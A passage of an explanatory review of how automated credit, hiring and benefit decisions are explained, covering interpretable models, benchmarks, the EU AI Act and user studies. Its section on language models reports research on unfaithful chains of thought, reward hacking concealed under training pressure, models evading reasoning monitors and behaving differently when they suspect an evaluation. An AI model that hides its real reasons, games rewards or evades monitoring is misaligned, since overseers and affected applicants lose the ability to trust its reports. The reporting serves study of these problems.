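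Once a lender has chosen a model, a refusal letter can be right or wrong about which changes to an applicant's record would have reversed the decision. The evidence supports this, but not the stronger assumption that the decision had a few main reasons. The reasons depend on the model the lender chose, and an equally accurate one might have refused the applicant for other reasons, or accepted her. A letter that lists "too many inquiries" may therefore describe the model's decision correctly without showing that her inquiries make her a worse risk.

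### Rudin's case against explaining complex models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that operators should stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She argued that if a simpler explanation always matched a complex model, the operator could use it in place of the model, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that is right for 90 per cent of people misleads the other 10 per cent, who cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

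She added that complexity often brings little extra accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age or income. Predictive multiplicity supports this claim, because if very many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

Her main example was a list of three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 facts and whose formula is a trade secret.

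The match is striking, but neither method is very good. On records from the same source, the best linear model that Marx and colleagues found still misjudged 33 per cent of the test cases. Rearrest may be hard to predict from such data, in which case a short list does as well as anything else. That is still a reason to prefer the short list, but it does not show that short lists do well on data that allow better predictions.

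Rudin also used COMPAS to show that a poor explanation can wrongly make a system look biased, as well as hide bias. Journalists at ProPublica had fitted a simple formula to the scores and concluded that race influenced them. Rudin objected that the formula was an inaccurate copy of COMPAS, which might have used age and criminal history in a way the formula missed. A published rule list would have shown which factors determined the scores.

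Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts her criticism of explanations but argues that her remedy is no longer available where institutions rely on large language models, since "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This objection is fair for systems that read free text but weaker for credit scoring, where the inputs are mostly tabular data.

### How much accuracy a simple model costs

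The best evidence on accuracy for data in tables comes from TabArena, a public benchmark that compares prediction methods on 51 data sets and gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. *TabArena* (2025) reports that the best method in the first results had a rating of 1,569 and the best linear model 919. On the usual Elo scale, the best method would beat the best linear model in about 98 of 100 comparisons.

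The gap has since grown. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard in which linear models score between 861 and 988, below an untuned random forest (a large collection of decision trees). In the ratings from *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the top model scores almost 2,000.

Most of the leading methods are now *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A lender can give such a network the records of past customers and a new applicant and get a prediction, without fitting the network to its own data. *TabTune* (2025) found these models typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than strong tree-based models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The newest foundation models did best on average, with the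 largest gains where records were few or defaults were rare.

Applicants would benefit from such gains too, because two more percentage points of accuracy would mean 200 fewer wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants. But *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls the networks' processing opaque, although it found some interpretable structure inside one of them. The networks also make it harder to guarantee that an auditor can rerun a decision, because the lender would have to keep the exact table of past customers it gave the network that day.

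These rankings probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. An Elo rating shows how often a method wins, but not by how much. Linear models are also weak examples of interpretable models. A better example is the *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes each input's contribution to a prediction as exact, so a reader could check a score much as they would check one against SCHUFA's points table.

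Simple models can predict nearly as well as the best ones on data about people. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 at predicting heart disease from survey answers, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for a foundation model. The explainable model processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. In Catalonia, points tables for predicting reoffending reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy among reoffenders and the accuracy among everyone else) of 70.0 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for CatBoost.

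Rudin's claim therefore holds for some important data sets and fails for others. A lender cannot know in advance whether it holds for its own data, but it can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy. If the difference is a tenth of a percentage point, accuracy is a weak reason to use a model that nobody can understand.

### A ranking of explanation methods for the EU AI Act

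Operators that keep complex models need to choose an explanation method, and in Europe the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, now affects that choice. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten methods by how well they meet the law's explanation requirements. A legal expert first worked out which properties each provision requires, such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. The researchers then scored each method from 1 to 5 on every property, based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised all of them.

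For the provision on explanations to affected people, SHAP got 5 out of 5 on both measures of faithfulness, 4 on both measures of robustness and 3 for brevity. As fractions of the maximum, these average to

$$\frac{1.0+0.8+0.6}{3}=0.80.$$

Anchors came second with 0.68, and LIME's marks work out to only 0.40. SHAP also came first for the duties to document a system and inform its operators.

The ranking summarises expert judgement and involves no new experiment. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. They showed that the order holds when the legal weights change, but they did not vary the marks, which can also change the result. If SHAP had received 3 instead of 5 for faithfulness, its total would be 0.67, just behind Anchors.

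SHAP's high mark could reasonably be lower. The researchers acknowledge that its fast approximations can be less faithful than exact values. The mark also rests partly on the mathematical properties that make SHAP unique, and one of these, completeness, is an assumption of the impossibility theorem. SHAP's 4 for resistance to manipulation looks generous too, because Slack and colleagues fooled it. The study left out interpretable models used directly for decisions, so it cannot show whether a published points table would serve affected people better than any of the ten.

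### From benchmark data to systems in use

Much of this research uses models that researchers train themselves on a few public data sets, such as the COMPAS records from Florida and the German Credit data. These studies can show that SHAP and LIME often conflict, but not whether a particular bank uses either method or how it turns the output into the reasons in its letters. Loan data also usually leave out refused applicants, which creates the selective labels problem.

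In the Catalan study, the version of RisCanvi in use had a balanced accuracy of only 55.3 per cent and failed to flag 84 per cent of the people who went on to reoffend. Singh and Castillo raised balanced accuracy to about 70 per cent by using 17 times as many records and a new way of identifying who had reoffended, which staff had rarely had time to do by hand. Using a complex model instead of a simple one added less than a point. Comparing methods on a clean, finished data set could not have revealed that the main problem was the records.

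RisCanvi was already an interpretable type of model, a weighted sum of 43 facts. But Singh and Castillo note that prisoners and the staff who assess them typically cannot see the scoring rule behind such systems.

Benchmarks also treat the recorded facts as true. Suppose a lender told our applicant, whose address date was recorded wrongly, that her recent move was a main reason for the refusal. That explanation would pass every test of faithfulness because the date did lower her score by 94 points, even though she has not moved in twenty years.

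## Tests of the reasons that language models give for their decisions

A large language model could now write the letter that blames our applicant's refusal on a recent move. Such a model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and can write fluently about almost anything. In some settings the model also makes the decision. A recruiter can give it a CV and get back a yes or no with a few sentences of reasons. SHAP would give the recruiter a row of numbers instead, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that neither loan officers nor applicants read those.

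The reasons a language model writes for its decisions are easy to follow, but the model generates them piece by piece, and nothing in that process ensures that they match what led to the decision. Fluent writing can also make a baseless reason convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people, who followed an AI's predictions more often when a written explanation came with them, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

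### Planting a hint

Researchers check stated reasons by changing something and watching the result:

1. Give the model a case and record its answer.
2. Add a hint about the answer, or change a detail that should not matter, such as a name, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to fit.
4. Read the stated reasons in those cases and count how many mention the hint or the detail.

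Researchers often use a percentage to measure a language model's faithfulness, or how accurately its explanations reflect the reasons for its answers. In a simple example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had to choose between two candidates, a man and a woman. It was more than twice as likely to choose the woman, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. If those were the real reasons, swapping the candidates' genders should not have changed its choice. But after the swap it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations never mentioned gender. The example draws on work by Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that language models' explanations can misrepresent the reasons for their answers.

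Newer "reasoning models" write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the result. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this record is accurate in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by adding hints to test questions. According to a Brazilian press report, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the chain of thought often gave a made-up argument for the wrong answer and didn't mention the hint.

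These averages depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its text acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the rate also changes with the classifier used to judge whether a text mentions a hint.

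Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin that did this with *probes*, which are small classifiers. Before the model had written any of its working, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of another language model that had read all of that working.

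### CVs and loan applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on a task closer to a real job application than exam questions with hints are. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they gave leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, real CVs under names that signalled different races and genders. The models had to decide whether to offer an interview, and every prompt included a warning against discrimination.

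When given only the task, the models treated candidates almost alike whatever their names. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, always in favour of black over white candidates and women over men. The reasoning that the models wrote out before deciding still gave neutral-sounding grounds for the result.

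*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measures such gaps with 24,024 pairs of CVs per model, as

$$\Delta_{\text{race}}=\bigl[\hat P(\text{yes}\mid\text{White})-\hat P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Black})\bigr]\times 100.$$

If the gap is 12 percentage points in either direction, changing the name changes the result for at least 12 of every 100 CVs. But each applicant sees only one result and one set of reasons, and those reasons may fit the CV well.

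Deleting the names would not necessarily help. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models' decisions also differed between these CVs, although the researchers concede that a college can signal things other than race. To reduce the gaps, they compared the model's internal numbers for the two groups, found the direction in which these differed, and moved every CV to the midpoint along it. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 per cent in all cases and usually below 1 per cent. An operator that only rents a model over the internet generally can't do this, because it has no access to those numbers.

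Results for credit are more mixed. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri, Marti and colleagues had three small language models estimate whether borrowers from the American lender LendingClub would repay. They also asked each model whether a given fact, such as a high ratio of debt to income, would help or hurt an application, and compared the reply with SHAP values for the model's estimates. The replies and SHAP values agreed on the lender's risk grade. All three models labelled a high ratio of debt to income as harmful, but the SHAP values for Gemma-2-9B suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of the chance of repayment.

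It isn't clear whether the model's reply or SHAP was wrong. In Bilodeau's tests, SHAP did little better than guessing on this question. AlMarri and colleagues also had to approximate SHAP by revealing the inputs in only four random orders, which still took about 440 runs of the model per loan. Raising the debt ratio on real applications and running the model again would have been a better check. None of the three models predicted repayment as well as an ordinary tree-based model, so a lender with good records had little reason to use them for loan decisions.

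### Training a model not to mention its shortcuts

An operator that finds a forbidden reason in a model's text may want to train the model to stop writing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures on what such training can do. They come from a small run in which the training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, a model sometimes engages in *reward hacking*, using a shortcut to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

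Features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common over the same run. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which the reasoning did not mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run with the drop was not part of any production model.

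If a firm penalised a hiring model for every mention of gender in its reasons, the model might stop mentioning gender but make the same decisions. The firm would then lose the one place where gender's influence was visible. Google says it avoids training against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, according to thezvi's newsletter review of the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### The case for reading the text anyway

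Some researchers accept these results but still think written reasoning is valuable. "CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness" is a 2025 post by Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (CoT is short for chain of thought). One argument for this view is that the usual test is too strict. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the steps of a model's reasoning without being mentioned by name. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

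Google's figures also support this side. At the start of the run, before the training had taken effect, the text mentioned about 89% of the shortcuts. thezvi adds that Google considers monitoring written reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and that Google's new model can often defeat this monitoring but does worse on hard tasks when it does so. That makes sense if the model needs the written steps to solve the problem.

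Text can also bring up things that nobody thought to ask about. An attribution chart covers only a fixed list of inputs, so it could never show, for example, that a model was treating a case as a test. In a study by OpenAI that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the sessions examined from real use. (This is also a reason not to assume that models behave the same way in tests as at work.)

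SHAP, a feature attribution method, did poorly in Bilodeau's experiment, so a language model's written reasons would not need to be very informative to improve on it. But most studies of written reasons don't compare them with a feature attribution chart for the same decisions. AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP as the standard for judging written reasons, so their work can't settle which is more informative. The two also fail in different ways, since a chart always gives gender a number if gender is a listed feature, while a written explanation may leave it out.

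A mention is therefore much better evidence than silence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that gender swayed a decision, and that the text would mention this a quarter of the time, the rate for hints with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose also that the text never blames gender wrongly. If gender does come up, the auditor has found the problem. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to

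$$\frac{0.2\times 0.75}{0.2\times 0.75+0.8}\approx 0.16.$$

Reading a model's reasoning can make an auditor worse at finding violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of an earlier model's actions and missed 19 per cent of the violations. It missed 51 per cent when it also received the earlier model's full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI has not explained the increase or given the number of records, and that other researchers have found cases where the reasoning helped to catch problems that could not be found from the actions alone.

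An applicant sees the decision letter but not the model's reasoning, and the two can differ, which is the subject of *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). The operator may not see the reasoning either. Google removed developers' access to the full reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a change that users on its forum called a "massive regression", according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*.

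### When the language model only writes the letter

An operator can avoid some of these problems by having another system make the decision and using the language model only to explain it. For credit decisions, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that language models are best at putting into words an attribution ranking that others can audit, and should not replace the method that produces the ranking. The explanation can then be no better than the ranking it describes.

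A language model can give an incomplete reason for a refusal even for benefits, where the rules are written down and the model can read them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested this on seven sets of rules: three for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four for access to computer systems. Twenty language models received refused requests with the rules and explained the refusals. In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than the permitted 100,000 dollars in assets and also owned a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B blamed only the assets and cited the right regulation. A family following this explanation could bring its assets below the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home.

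The general condition is short. Call a set of facts a reason if it is enough for refusal whatever the other facts are, and no smaller part of it would be. Let $\Delta$ be the facts that the explanation names, leaving out what the person is applying for. Some change to those facts can reverse the refusal exactly when

$$\Delta\cap R\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every reason }R.$$

The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}. The explanation named only the first, so nothing the family did about it could be enough.

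When several reasons applied, 37 per cent of the explanations that gave one of them in full would not have been enough to reverse the refusal. The strongest commercial models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave explanations that could lead to a reversal in 92 to 99 per cent of these cases. Models small enough to run on modest hardware did so in 23 to 70 per cent. When there were four or more reasons, the strongest models averaged 84 per cent. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule behind the refusal, improved the results of all 14 weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

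An operator that has another language model check its letters should ask about the usefulness of the explanations as well as their correctness. Three models that rated whether the stated reasons were correct gave high marks to 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations, and the marks hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated whether acting on the explanation would get the request allowed, its ratings separated the two almost perfectly.

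The language model also needs the rules. Without them, the one larger model that Arunkumar tested this way dropped from 97 to 58 per cent overall, and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing. Even when a reversal is possible, the letter may not explain how to get one. Arunkumar took letters addressed to the applicant, made exactly the changes they proposed and ran the rules again. This reversed the decision for 8 to 56 per cent of the letters, depending on the model.

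All the cases were artificial, and Arunkumar gave every combination of facts the same weight, so the results do not measure how often real claimants get such letters. In the three benefit programmes, between 45 and 86 per cent of the refusals with several reasons would have stood whatever else the person did, because of facts such as citizenship that an applicant can't reasonably be told to change. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' letters make that clear.

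## Experiments on what people understand from explanations

A letter can state every rule behind a refusal and still leave the reader with the wrong idea of what to do next. Researchers test what people understand by showing volunteers an explanation, then asking them questions or observing their decisions. In experiments on loan decisions, for example, some volunteers act as applicants who want to know why they were refused and what they can do about it. Others act as loan officers who see a model's advice and decide whether to follow it. An explanation that helps the loan officer may not help the applicant.

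Some studies test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do, or to say what follows from an explanation. Others ask people whether they understand the model, trust it or find it fair. This is easier, but the answers can be a poor guide to what people know.

### Answers that an explanation does not contain

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked at the questions an applicant would ask. They trained a small neural network on records of home-equity credit and told participants that it scored requests for a higher credit card limit. First they interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no training in machine learning. The model had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31, and each interviewee saw three explanations of it:

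- a SHAP chart;
- a counterfactual;
- a set of curves, one for each fact, showing how the score would move if that fact changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which three facts mattered most, whether a given fact helped or hurt, whether more of it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No explanation contains all four answers. The SHAP chart gives the first two, the curves give the last two, and the counterfactual gives only the last.

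The interviewees generally read the explanations correctly. When an explanation didn't contain an answer, they rarely noticed and worked one out from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine thought that the facts in the counterfactual must be the most important ones. All nine judged a fact's importance from the shape of its curve. Four took a negative SHAP value to show which way the fact should change, and one of them concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference is unreliable. People who receive American refusal letters may make a similar guess, because the senders don't have to say whether a listed factor was too high or too low.

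Giving people more explanations did not solve the problem. When interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. It never told people why the first explanation could not answer their question, so they kept misreading it.

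Xuan and colleagues therefore built a conversational guide that first explains why the current explanation cannot settle the question, then shows one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP charts and half curves. Within each half, some people got only the explanation and a short note, some got a chatbot that only pointed out the limits, and some got the full guide. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

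| Correct answers (per cent) | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, all ten questions | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| SHAP chart, the six it cannot answer | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| Curves, the six they cannot answer | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Some of this gain may have come from people getting into the habit of ticking "cannot tell", because more than three quarters of the questions they typed went beyond the explanation they were shown, and the guide kept replying that it could not answer. But that habit would have lowered their scores on the four answerable questions, and with SHAP charts those scores rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. The people with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, and nobody tested whether six minutes with a good leaflet would have helped as much.

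People who had the guide did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than people who had only the short note did. People who misread a chart evidently did not find it especially hard to read.

### How much a faithful explanation helps

Computer scientists put much effort into making explanations more faithful, on the assumption that people will then understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people who had university degrees. They saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve had one peak or dip that decided its class, hidden among random ones, and a coloured band was meant to mark it. For one group, the band was in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the correct position by 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

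Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answer for 20 new ones. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 69.0 per cent | 14 of 51 |
| 85 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 17 of 51 |
| 70 per cent | 54.4 per cent | 4 of 50 |
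| 55 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 2 of 48 |

An explanation that was 70 per cent correct was therefore almost useless. The difference in results between explanations that were 100 and 85 per cent correct could be chance. Even with a fully correct explanation, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and many of the others did little better than guessing.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with the worst explanations, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent in the group with perfect ones. Across all groups, people's ratings of the explanations had little to do with how well they predicted the AI's answers.

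The task was deliberately abstract, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A loan applicant does know something about money, which may help her understand an explanation or lead her to see sense where there is none. But she gets only one letter, with no practice rounds and no feedback on whether she has read it correctly. Lenders therefore probably could not expect the same 69 per cent from their customers.

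### Trust that grows without understanding

Many studies record only how people feel about an explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that 128 participants felt they understood explanation charts better, and trusted the AI more, when a language model had added a text about them. The average gains were 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes, which are usually considered small to medium effects. The result is plausible, but the ratings don't measure whether participants learned anything true about the AI. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability is associated with only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

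Trust can also rise when an explanation has no content. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use an app that recommended meals. Some got real reasons for the recommendations, some got sentences that sounded like reasons but contained no information, and some got no explanation. The empty sentences produced about as much trust as the real reasons.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, asked 83 people to judge a plainly unjust model. It predicted that every black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. Since most candidates in the data had passed, the model was still right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 94.8 per cent for a model that predicted everybody would pass. Each participant looked at eight candidates and decided who would pass.

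Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy figures. A third group saw all of that plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and the real exam results of three similar candidates. None of this information showed which facts the model used, though all of it was true, unlike in fairwashing, where the operator misrepresents the model.

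The group with the most information agreed with the model on 82.6 per cent of the candidates, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. When its members got a candidate wrong, they were following the model 89 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the others. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. Twelve of the 28 people in the least-informed group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

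The study was small, and the groups did not differ significantly when asked directly about gender bias, overall bias or ethics. It is weak evidence about honest feature attributions, since a chart that listed only race and sex would have shown what the model relied on. The result does apply to a long letter full of accurate but irrelevant figures. A rejected black candidate would be worse placed than the participants because he would see only his own result, surrounded by his grades and class rank, while they could compare eight predictions.

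### When the reader is the one who decides

An explanation can also affect applicants indirectly, through the caseworker who reviews a model's advice. Showing the caseworker the model's reasoning is meant to help them spot its mistakes.

The best-known test of whether interpretable models help people is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who first published it in 2018. Several thousand online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two facts or eight, and only some participants saw its formula. Those who saw a formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's estimate for a new flat, but no better at following the model when it was right. People who saw the formula were also worse at correcting the model when it badly misjudged an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected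 that the additional numbers distracted them. Following Cynthia Rudin's advice to use interpretable models may therefore give reviewers a better idea of how a model works without making them better at catching its errors.

Written reasons have had similar effects. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. They saw a language model's prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made a meaningful difference to accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and extremely persuasive ones did not increase agreement further. The explanations also made participants less able to tell good advice from bad, even though they learned after every case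 whether they had been right, which a caseworker would rarely find out so quickly.

Some experiments do find benefits. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan requests each. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Feature attributions did not make decisions more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although participants found them less understandable. Counterfactuals also made people more willing to follow the AI when it was right. That is useful in a loan officer but does not help an applicant whom the AI has misjudged.

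*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct benefit for the people being judged. The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: without help, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against a racial group. The advice and charts were simulated, and the advice was right only half the time. The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between black and white candidates and between men and women. These gaps were smallest when participants saw the chart.

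Unfortunately, the number of decisions also differed between the conditions. Even an unbiased person will do somewhat better on one group than the other by luck, and luck evens out as the number of decisions grows. If someone is right with probability $p$ and judges $m$ candidates from each group, the average gap from luck alone is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in every condition, which gives the last column below.

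| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 28 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 20 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter. But the gaps they measured are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not good evidence that the chart reduced bias, or that there was any bias to reduce. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart only 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent of the time, and they rated the system with the chart as the hardest to use. The idea is worth testing again with equal numbers of decisions.

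A human review helps an applicant if the reviewer overrules the model when it is wrong about her. So far, these experiments give little reason to think that an explanation makes the reviewer more likely to do so. Most of the participants were online volunteers, though, and an experienced caseworker might use the same explanation better.

### Whether a decision seems fair

Other experiments test whether a decision seems just to people in the applicant's position. In 2018 Binns and colleagues presented written cases, including loan applications, with four styles of explanation. One described how much each fact had counted, another what would have changed the result, a third a similar past case, and the fourth statistics about people like the applicant. The style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when the same participant saw several styles. When participants saw only one, as a refused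 applicant normally does, differences between the cases obscured the effect of style.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five styles of explanation. The explanations generally improved understanding, but how fair people thought a decision was depended more on whether it was favourable than on how it was explained.

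There is also no style of explanation that people generally like best. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had people rate six styles in scenarios such as one where a bank refuses a retired woman of 67 a loan to renovate her home. Participants did not find explanations that contrast a decision with a different outcome more understandable or preferable overall, though theorists often recommend them because people explain things to each other that way. Ratings varied with the situation and the person.

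Perceived fairness is a doubtful goal for an explanation. If an explanation convinces someone that an unjust refusal was fair, they have less reason to contest it. An operator that chose its letters by fairness ratings could therefore satisfy more customers while correcting fewer mistakes.

### From volunteers to people with something at stake

In most of these experiments, the model's decision does not affect the participant. A 2016 experiment by Kizilcec, cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), is an exception. Students on an online course received real grades, which software calculated from marks given by other students. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally with or without an explanation. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they received a short account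 of how the calculation worked. When the account also included the detailed figures, the gain in trust disappeared. Explanations therefore seem to matter most to people who are disappointed, so studies in which participants lose nothing may underestimate their effect.

Volunteers who pretend to apply for a loan can test a system in ways that real applicants usually cannot. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) had seven friends and neighbours submit invented loan applications to an AI system and interviewed them about its explanations. By trying different incomes, one participant found that the system accepted 30,000 and refused 25,000. Seven people are too few to support general conclusions.

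Applicants who are actually refused would probably misread explanations in the same ways as Xuan and colleagues' participants, who were ordinary people with no special knowledge of AI reading about a credit decision. A refused applicant has more reason to read carefully, but she also badly wants to know what to change, and this was the question people most often tried to answer from a SHAP chart, which didn't contain the answer. It is less certain that she would gain as much from the guide, because participants had to ask it at least five questions about each practice applicant, and someone who has just been refused may stop after one.

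None of these experiments could measure how often real applicants recognise mistakes in their own files. To do that, researchers would have to follow people a lender has refused and count how many find an error and get the decision changed.

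## Surveys and citizens' juries on what people know and want

A refused applicant will look for mistakes in her file only if she suspects that software used it to judge her, and many people have no reason to suspect this. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the institute, a British research body, ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. The institutes invited people at random from a standing panel. Of those who took part, 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars and 90 per cent of facial recognition in policing, but only 24 per cent had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18 per cent of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

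The researchers did not ask people whether a bank had used such a tool on them, because they expected the question to be hard to answer. The share who know that this has happened to them is probably smaller than the share who have heard of such tools. But some people who know that banks use credit scores may not think of a score as AI. People are unsure what terms like "AI" and "algorithmic decision-making" cover. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for the British government, some participants named supermarket self-checkouts as an example of algorithmic decision-making.

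Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned focus groups on automated hiring. According to Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, participants often assumed that either a person or a machine makes the decision, rather than both. An applicant who assumes this may well believe that a recruiter turned her down, when in fact software ranked her CV too low for the recruiter to see it.

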